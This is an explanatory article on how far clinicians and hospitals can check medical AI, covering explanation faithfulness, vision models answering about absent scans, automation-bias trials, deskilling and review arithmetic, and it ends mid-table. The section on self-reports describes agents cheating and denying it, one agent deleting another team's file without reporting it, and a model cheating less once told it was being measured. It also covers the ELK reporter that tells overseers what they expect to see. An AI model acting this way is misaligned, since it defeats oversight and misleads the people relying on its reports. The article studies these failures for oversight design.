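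Treatment can also remove the evidence of whether a warning was right. If a program warns of sepsis, a doctor gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, either the warning was right and the treatment worked, or the patient was never in danger. The doctor can't tell which, because nobody observes what would have happened without the antibiotics.

The effect on a hospital's statistics can be large. Suppose that 40 of 100 sepsis alarms are correct, and that treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of those 40 patients. The 60 patients with false alarms stay well, so only 10 patients deteriorate. A hospital that counts deterioration as proof of a correct alarm would conclude that the program is right 10% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. A hospital that counts everyone treated for sepsis as a case of sepsis would get 100%, because every alarm led to treatment. Recording alarms without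 showing them to anyone would avoid both errors, but staff would miss warnings they could have acted on.

### When checking costs as much as the task

Sometimes an operator has the information needed to check a claim but not enough time to do it. Suppose a doctor needs 20 minutes to read a chart and write a discharge summary. Reading an AI draft takes three minutes, so the hospital expects to save 17. Tracing each statement in the draft back to the chart takes perhaps six more minutes. To confirm that the draft leaves out nothing important, the doctor must read the whole chart, which was most of the original work.

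Omissions are therefore harder to detect than false statements, which give the reader something to look up. A hospital that plans its staffing around three-minute reviews has in effect decided not to check for omissions. Checking one draft in ten in full would show how often drafts leave things out, but it would not catch omissions in the other nine patients' drafts.

### Explanations that persuade either way

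An operator can judge a recommendation with less effort by reading the reasons given for it. This works if good advice tends to come with better reasons than bad advice. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*.

Each student worked through 15 exam-style cases, each with five possible treatments, for 3,855 decisions in all. The students divided 100 percentage points among the options, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then revised their figures. The researchers paid them under a rule that rewards honest probabilities. About half the students also saw a written explanation. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% on a separate test without AI.

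Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The average effect was positive:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points

The explanations made wrong advice more convincing too, which is a problem for an overseer who has to tell good advice from bad. The students revised their beliefs as though explained advice was 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong, both above its actual accuracy. Explanations also made the students more certain when the advice was wrong. A hospital that cares only about average accuracy might still want the explanations.

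Displaying the AI's uncertainty did not solve the problem. When the AI gave advice such as "70% B, 30% A", explanations of wrong advice lowered performance by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points when it gave a single recommendation. Among the most competent students, those who were appropriately unsure of their own judgment lost 12.4 points when explained advice was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the result to the way language models write. A model bases its advice and its explanation on the same reading of the case, so the explanation is just as fluent when that reading is wrong. People who are unsure often hesitate or hedge, and listeners take that into account. The students had only the text of each question, but a physician on a ward can examine the patient or open the chart. Trials that give physicians wrong advice test how much that helps.

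### Stated reasons and actual causes

An AI's explanation can be accurate about the patient without being "faithful", which is the term researchers use for an explanation that describes what actually produced the output. For example, a program might report a suspected blood clot and give the patient's swollen leg as the reason, when it would have produced the same output for anyone whose referral mentioned a clot. That explanation would be unfaithful even if the leg were swollen and the patient had a clot.

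*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. A reviewer therefore cannot establish by reading whether the reasoning led to the answer; someone has to change something and see whether the answer changes. The review describes a test by Afolabi and colleagues that removes steps from a model's medical reasoning one at a time and counts a step as a cause only if its removal changes the prediction.

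Another method is to plant a misleading hint and see whether the model mentions it. Earlier general tests used exam questions, and *Lie to Me* (2026) summarizes one that tried six types of hint on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence was either a fabricated clinical claim that favored a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct.

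They then examined a subset of 1,153 questions to see whether each model's final response mentioned the planted sentence:

| Model | Chose the planted answer: fabricated evidence | Chose the planted answer: bare assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

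The bare assertion misled the models more often than the fabricated evidence did, and their responses mentioned it less often. When a response did not mention it, an operator could not reliably tell whether the assertion had misled the model. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted answer in 61% of the responses that did not mention the assertion, compared with 2% of those that did not mention the fabricated evidence.

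The two open models also produce a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final response. These traces omitted the planted sentence only 2% to 19% of the time, but providers of leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, generally withhold the full trace. Linzmayer and Elhadad had another model check the traces and final responses for signs of outside influence. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught up to 78% of the misled decisions from the traces but at most 32% from the final responses. They had refined its instructions on the same data, so it may do worse on new cases.

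These were multiple-choice questions with an artificial hint in a fixed place. Hospital charts contain messier hints, such as a mistaken diagnosis that staff copy from one note to the next until it looks like established history.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical facts in questions they gave to AI models, for example by reversing a negation or altering the patient's age. In one case they asked Llama-3.1-8B which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and then changed "acute" to "chronic". The model's reasoning was still about the acute illness, and its answer stayed the same. Across the models with readable reasoning, 72.9% of the clinically meaningful edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

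That figure does not mean that 72.9% of the answers were wrong. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. But the reasoning did not reflect the new fact. When Xu and colleagues corrupted the reasoning and let the models continue from it, accuracy hardly changed. The models were also just as accurate when they answered without written reasoning. So the written reasoning contributed little to the answers on these questions. Most of the models with readable reasoning were small, and the team could not read the reasoning of the commercial ones.

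Researchers disagree about how much to infer from such tests. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that some regard an omitted hint as unfaithful reasoning, while others think a model can omit an influence and still give a faithful account. They also cite work in which monitoring performed well because the model had to write out the relevant steps to complete the task. Exam questions that a model can answer from memory do not require this, so they may understate how well written reasoning works as a safeguard.

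### Scans that nobody supplied

An AI model can describe an image it never received, so a detailed description of a scan doesn't prove that the model examined it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which accept both images and text, questions about images without attaching the images. The questions covered 20 subject areas. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

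The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of medical image without providing the images, 200 times for each type. It reported disease more often than normal findings, and common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's skin photograph fails to upload, such a model may diagnose melanoma without indicating that it received no image.

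High benchmark scores do not rule out this behavior. On six standard tests, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the researchers withheld the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Using patterns in the questions, it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average without access to the X-rays.

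A model can make the same kind of error when given an unrelated image. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), Aya-Vision-32B received an irrelevant picture with a question about opacities near the right kidney, and described the opacities as probable calcium deposits.

More recent models did better with a blank image but still made errors when only the relevant part was missing. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The study used software to erase a lesion, such as a polyp, from each of 219 medical images by filling in the area. For comparison, it filled in a different area of each image in the same way, leaving the lesion intact. The models were asked one yes-or-no question about each image.

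None of the models reported the finding on a plain gray image. On images with the lesion erased, they still reported it 41.1% to 61.6% of the time, compared with 9.0% to 30.9% on unedited images without a lesion. The models had been right on 82.9% to 88.8% of the original images with lesions, so their ordinary accuracy was little help in predicting this error. Some erasures may have left signs of disease behind, but in 20 cases where specialists accepted the erasure, the models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time.

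Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images, after which it reported erased lesions only 9.6% of the time. But when tested on the same kind of lesion in 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, it did no better than the model they had started from.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that an operator cannot tell from the output alone whether an answer about an attached image came from the image. A radiologist can also look at the scan, but a family doctor who cannot interpret that type of scan has only the text.

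### Asking the system about its own conduct

An AI's report on its work comes from the same process that did the work, so one fault can affect both. If half of a chart fails to load, the program may receive no sign that anything is missing and report that it reviewed the whole chart.

Asking a system "Are you sure?" is a weak check because it can change the answer without making it more reliable. Lavinda gave ChatGPT laboratory results with five planted errors. It found three when she asked for a routine evaluation, and the other two when she added that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. But it also raised speculative concerns about correct results. In one case it recognized a unit error but kept a wrong conclusion that depended on it. The pilot had only six conversations.

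A system can also misreport its own conduct in a way that makes its work look better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, counting a model as cheating if it went outside a task's permitted scope or took a prohibited action. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. AISI used an automated monitor that read each model's reasoning and actions, and it treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

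Cheating rates differ greatly between AI agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, but they don't explain a gap this large.

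According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A comparable failure in a hospital would be clearing a backlog of unread test results by marking them as read. The scenarios were not medical, and agents may cheat at a different rate on a hospital ward.

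Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges to measure cheating by AI agents, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds known shortcuts into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a grader that flagged some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. The flags at first looked like grader errors based on the model's own account of its solutions, but the code used different numbers from those in the account. In one test environment, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% after peralice added a line stating that the environment measured agent behavior. These experiments were quick and tentative, but they suggest that an agent's behavior during an announced audit may be a poor guide to its behavior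 at other times.

Records outside the agent's control can still expose a false report. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, includes 25 incidents involving both overreach and deception. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. An operator who sees only the final message lacks that evidence. An operator also cannot verify a system's report of how much care or computing effort it allocated if no one else has the figures.

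### Eliciting latent knowledge

It is difficult to solve the problem by training a system to report truthfully. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that controls a vault containing a diamond, while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, so the camera view would still look right. An AI that models the vault in detail may contain the information that the diamond is gone. That information is "latent" because it is inside the system but not in anything the people can see.

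To get at this information, developers could train a component called a reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using training answers supplied by people. Two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator answers from the AI's internal information about the vault, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. They give the same answers when the person is right but differ when the camera misleads the person, and in those cases the training label is wrong too.

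Let s be the actual state, o what the observer sees, and h(o) what the observer concludes from o. Training rewards the reporter for matching h(o), so it never penalizes a human simulator, which outputs h(o). It does penalize a truthful reporter, which always outputs s, whenever h(o) ≠ s.

Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 hospital charts "stable" or "unstable" and gets 20 wrong because the charts are misleading. If AIs are scored on how many of these labels their reports match, an AI that always reports the truth scores 980, while one that correctly predicts the reviewer's labels scores 1,000. A more careful reviewer would make fewer errors, but each remaining error would still reward a false report.

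Training on such labels can favor a human simulator, but may not always produce one. A simulator has to model the observer as well as the patient, which may be harder to learn than reading out information the system already has. Developers could also try to penalize unnecessary complexity. Christiano, Cotra and Xu examined proposals of this kind by looking for a case where each would fail, and they left the problem open.

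*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests part of this problem with four text datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether an outcome occurred. In some examples, tampering makes every measurement positive even though the outcome did not occur. A detector has to separate these from real successes. The paper's methods outperformed simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

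A clinical program that can write to the record auditors use to judge it could create the same problem without any intent to deceive. If every item on a task list is ticked, nurses may have done the work, or the program may only have ticked the boxes.

### Claims that are cheap to check

Many answers are hard to find but easy to check. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave this as a reason for optimism about supervising advanced AI. In medicine, a program may compare a patient's symptoms with thousands of rare diseases before it suggests one, and a single genetic test may then confirm it. If software marks a small bleed on a scan, a radiologist can look at that spot in seconds. A pharmacist can recalculate a dose. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, a child who weighs 20 kilograms should receive 300 milligrams, so a draft order for 3,000 milligrams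 is wrong.

These checks work whether or not the system's stated reasons are faithful. A radiologist who can see the bleed can confirm it without knowing why the software marked it. To that extent, an operator does not need a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

An AI's claim is easiest to check when it points to something specific. A radiologist can check "there is a bleed here" by looking at one place, but checking "there is no bleed" means reading the whole scan, which is the original task. No quick test can confirm "this patient can safely go home." Even when a quick check exists, the operator must be competent to do it, and someone has to carry it out.

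Some self-reports are also easy to check if the hospital has the right software. In the example of the urinary infection, the records software could log which notes the program opened. A nurse or physician with access to the log could then refute a false claim of "I reviewed the full chart" in seconds. But even if the log showed that the program had opened every note, it would not show whether any of them affected the recommendation.

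## Do clinicians catch an AI's mistakes?

Clinicians catch some of an AI's mistakes, but the share varies widely with the kind of mistake and how they receive the advice. In one simulation, intensive care physicians stopped 83% of dangerous drug doses. In other experiments, physicians kept following false information about their patients even as they saw outcomes that contradicted it.

Hospitals rely heavily on clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician who reviews AI output "the final filter". It adds that this arrangement depends on people reviewing the output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. To measure how well people catch errors, researchers usually plant the errors themselves, so they know the right answer in every case.

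### Flawed advice on diagnoses

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan and colleagues ran a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, which they report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, or ignore it and use ordinary references.

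Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the planned errors as subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participating physician had received. They graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participants with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases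 with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which the second group's advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss averaged about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

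The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the 14-point gap is hard to interpret. A physician who would score 75% alone and 90% with good advice will score 75% if she recognizes bad advice and ignores it. Her scores with good and bad advice then differ by 15 points, even though she caught every mistake. The 14 points may therefore combine help that the second group missed with harm from believing the errors.

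Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that any wrong information has this effect, whether or not it comes from a machine. A mistaken referral letter or a colleague's confident but wrong guess might have lowered the scores just as much. If so, the result is not evidence of automation bias in particular.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving three groups of physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from an AI, labeled as coming from a senior colleague, or presented as an unsigned note. Three other groups would receive correct advice under the same labels, and one group would receive no advice. If the wrong advice lowered scores more under the AI label than under the colleague's name, automation would be part of the cause. If it lowered them equally, physicians would be relying on wrong information whatever its source. The trial would need many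 more than 44 physicians, because the difference between two labels is likely to be smaller than the difference between good and bad advice, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants.

Training clinicians to distrust AI would help if the AI label is what persuades them, but not if they accept any plausible statement in a chart. A wrong diagnosis does the patient the same harm either way, but a faulty program can repeat its error in every hospital that uses it, whereas a colleague's wrong guess usually affects one patient.

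### False labels and visible outcomes

Physicians in the Lahore trial never learned how their patients fared. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that information immediately and tested whether they would use it to discover that an AI was wrong.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 105 physicians, with 13 years of experience on average, through the online platform Prolific. The physicians imagined treating a fictitious rare disease with a fictitious drug of unproven effectiveness. They saw 60 patients one at a time. According to an AI, 30 of the patients were highly sensitive to the drug and 30 had low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the AI's label, decided whether to treat, and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

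The labels were false. Whatever the label, 70% of patients who received the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct answer as the difference between the two recovery rates, 70 − 20 = 50.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct answer was 0.

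| Experiment | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Judged effectiveness | True effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | High sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug does nothing | Low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' trust in the labels helped make the labels look right. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, because more of the "high sensitivity" patients received the drug. A physician who compared total recoveries would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, the physician had to compare only treated patients, 70% of whom recovered under either label. If everyone had received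 the drug, about 21 patients in each group would have recovered. Following the false label therefore meant about seven fewer recoveries among the 30 "low sensitivity" patients.

That explanation does not work for the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group whatever the physicians did. The physicians still rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients with the "high" label. They also had good evidence that the drug was useless, because on average they left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and about 13 of those recovered anyway. Yet they rated the drug's effectiveness for this group at 47.

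Psychologists call this error a causal illusion. When many patients receive a treatment and many recover, people tend to credit the treatment and overlook the patients who recovered without it. Physicians who gave the useless drug more often also rated it more effective, although the correlation does not show which led to the other.

In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked the physicians how reliable they thought the AI was and what they thought of AI in general. Neither answer predicted how often they gave the drug or how far they followed the labels. This suggests that a hospital could not use a questionnaire to identify the reviewers who follow an AI too readily.

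The experiments were deliberately artificial. The patients in them had only a label, without the history and symptoms a real patient would have. The physicians were also not told whether the AI had been tested, and may have assumed it had. Doctors normally have good reason to follow a validated classification, and Vinas and colleagues think the physicians might have weighed the outcomes more seriously if the label had been marked "experimental".

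The objection about wrong information applies here too, since no group received the labels from a human expert. A 2025 study by the same researchers had found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, who were not explicitly told that the classification came from an AI. This suggests that the classification itself did much of the harm, although a direct comparison is unreliable because the participants differed.

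### Dangerous doses in intensive care

The most encouraging result comes from a simulated intensive care ward at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues asked 38 intensive care physicians to treat six patients with sepsis. Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher.

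The physicians examined the patient and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Then a screen showed doses that the researchers had written but that were presented as an AI's recommendations. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe because they called for far too much or too little of one or both treatments. One of these would have sharply increased the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. The physicians could revise their own prescription, and they had to say whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

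Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. That is a generous estimate of how often physicians noticed the error, because they asked for senior help 40% of the time before they had seen any recommendation.

Physicians who rejected a dose could still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured this influence as

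influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (AI's dose − initial dose)

Suppose a physician plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10, sees an AI recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18. The AI's influence is 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 0.2, meaning the physician moved a fifth of the way towards its dose. The physician would still count as having stopped the recommendation. In the study, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

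The 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked made 37% more fixations on the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe. They did not look more at its explanations, or look back more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. They had already examined the patient, so they may not have needed to look back.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, accepted a recommendation they had wanted to stop.

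### Why the results differ

The size of the errors probably explains much of the difference. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper on the simulation, reports that doctors who tested the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe ratings 93% of the time. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using such extreme doses may have exaggerated how often physicians stop unsafe advice. The errors in the Lahore trial were deliberately subtle. In the experiments with false labels, no single patient could reveal the error, so physicians had to keep a tally over dozens of cases.

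The studies also differed in when people saw the AI's output. The intensive care physicians had to commit to a dose before they saw the AI's, so they had something to compare it with. In the label experiments, participants saw the AI's classification first, and in Lahore the physicians could read the AI's advice whenever they liked.

The intensive care physicians also had more reason to be suspicious, because they knew that the AI had performed well on past records but that nobody had tested it on new patients. After every case, they had to consider whether to stop the recommendation, a question that staff on a busy ward rarely face so directly.

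Time pressure is a weaker explanation. The simulation set no deadline, and its cases took about seven minutes each. The physicians in Lahore had an average of 12.5 minutes, though they also had more to write. Neither study reproduced the interruptions and competing patients of a real intensive care unit.

Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, they cannot show how much each difference contributed. The 83% figure is best read as a measure of how well specialists handle gross errors in their own field after forming their own view. It would be a mistake to expect a tired generalist reading a plausible summary to do as well.

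### A warning from other models

A hospital could try to tell clinicians which AI outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

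The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. For this group, each recommendation came with a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families.

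The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be large or close to zero. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear whether either would work alone.

The result depends on the three other models recognizing the errors. In this trial, people had planted the errors in ChatGPT's output, and a model that answers the case correctly has a good chance of disagreeing with a planted error. Errors that a model makes by itself may be harder to flag, because different models are trained on much of the same text and may all be misled by the same detail in a chart. In such a common-cause failure, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

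A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a stronger test. It could also include a group that sees the other models' diagnoses without the colored light. If that group did equally well, the benefit would come from having a second opinion rather than from the light.

### Loss of skill

Reviewing an AI's output takes much of the same skill as doing the task. Bainbridge argued that automation in industrial plants removes the practice that maintains such skill. In Scientific American, the physician Robert Wachter says that even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their work as they come to depend on AI tools.

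The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the physician finds at least one adenoma. Patients of physicians with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

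Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so physicians still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 physicians had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

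Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that physicians who become used to the system are less motivated and focused when it is off. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of ability, which seems plausible because the physicians had an average of 27.6 years of experience and the drop came after only three months.

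But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the centers used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or busier physicians may have looked less carefully. The researchers still found the decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long each inspection took.

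The decline was also largest at the two centers that had started with the highest rates. Unusually high figures tend to fall back towards the average even if nothing has changed, an effect known as regression to the mean.

The detection rate in procedures done *with* AI is a further reason for caution. It was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same centers had achieved before they had the system. Since AI raises detection in most randomized trials, the lower rate suggests that the patients or the workload had changed in the second period. However, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and less attentive physicians might also do worse with the system on. Budzyń and colleagues take the same figures to suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the physicians in the comparison group had already become worse at working without it.

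*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of such skill loss only in the Polish study. It lists trends over time, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as other possible explanations for that study's result.

A later Norwegian trial did not find a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The trial measured the share of procedures in which the physician found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

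| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced physicians while they used it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate before they used it. For the experienced physicians, the confidence interval includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a moderate loss of skill is possible. The less experienced physicians were still learning, and they did their last-phase procedures on average about a year and a half after the first-phase ones, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

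The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish physicians worked without AI only on some days, while the Norwegian physicians had lost it completely and had time to get back into practice. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital whose system fails one morning, because the staff would have no time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although over such a long period it is again hard to separate the effect of AI from ordinary learning.

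Some skills may not be worth keeping once a better tool makes them unnecessary. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. According to Chehade, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the patient. His example is less reassuring about skills that people need to notice when the tool is wrong.

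### When review adds errors

A reviewer can also change outputs that were right. Suppose an AI errs in 5 of 100 cases. A reviewer corrects 60% of the errors but wrongly changes 4% of the correct outputs. Of the 5 errors, 2 remain. Of the 95 correct outputs, the reviewer spoils 3.8. The total is

(5 × 0.40) + (95 × 0.04) = 2 + 3.8 = 5.8

The reviewer has caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the patients are slightly worse off than if nobody had looked.

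Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil:

e × c > (1 − e) × w, and therefore w < (e × c) ÷ (1 − e)

With an AI error rate (e) of 5% and a reviewer who corrects 60% of those errors (c), the break-even rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.2%. A reviewer who wrongly changes more than about one correct output in 32 does more harm than good. Even for a reviewer who corrected every error, the break-even rate would be about 5.3%.

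As the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil:

| AI's error rate | Break-even rate if reviewer corrects 60% of errors | Break-even rate if reviewer corrects 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A more reliable AI may also make reviewers less likely to correct its errors, since AHRQ notes that complacency tends to be greater with highly reliable systems. If the AI's error rate fell from 5% to 1% and this caused the reviewer's correction rate to fall from 60% to 30%, the break-even rate would fall from 3.2% to 0.3%. Loss of skill would also lower the correction rate.

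The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. Suppose each of the AI's errors does ten times as much harm as a needless change by the reviewer. In the original example, the harm without review is 5 × 10 = 50 units. With review it is (2 × 10) + 3.8 = 23.8 units, so review cuts the harm by more than half even though the number of errors rises. If the reviewer's mistakes are more harmful than the AI's, review is even worse than the error count suggests.

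The intensive care simulation shows why the weighting matters. A third of its recommendations were unsafe, which no hospital would tolerate. If only 1% were unsafe, each 1,000 recommendations would include 10 unsafe ones and 990 safe ones. Physicians who stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones would stop about 8 and 287 respectively, so about 97% of their interventions would be against safe advice. This could still be worthwhile, because an extreme dose could kill, while stopping safe advice would usually mean replacing one reasonable dose with another. It would be much harder to justify if stopping the recommendation delayed urgent treatment.

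A hospital can reduce total errors by directing reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose a warning signal flags 10 of the 100 cases, and these contain 4 of the 5 errors. A reviewer with the same rates as before who checks only those 10 would, on average, correct 2.4 errors and spoil 0.24 correct outputs. That leaves 2.84 errors, compared with 5.8 when the same person reviewed everything. The fifth error, which the signal missed, would go unreviewed.

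## How should a manual override be designed?

A clinician who recognizes an error still needs a way to stop it and something to use in place of the machine. Both depend on what the clinician is overriding.

| What people do | Example | Control they need | What replaces the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reject advice | A physician declines a suggested dose | A way to refuse that takes no more effort than accepting | The physician's own decision, based on the original data |
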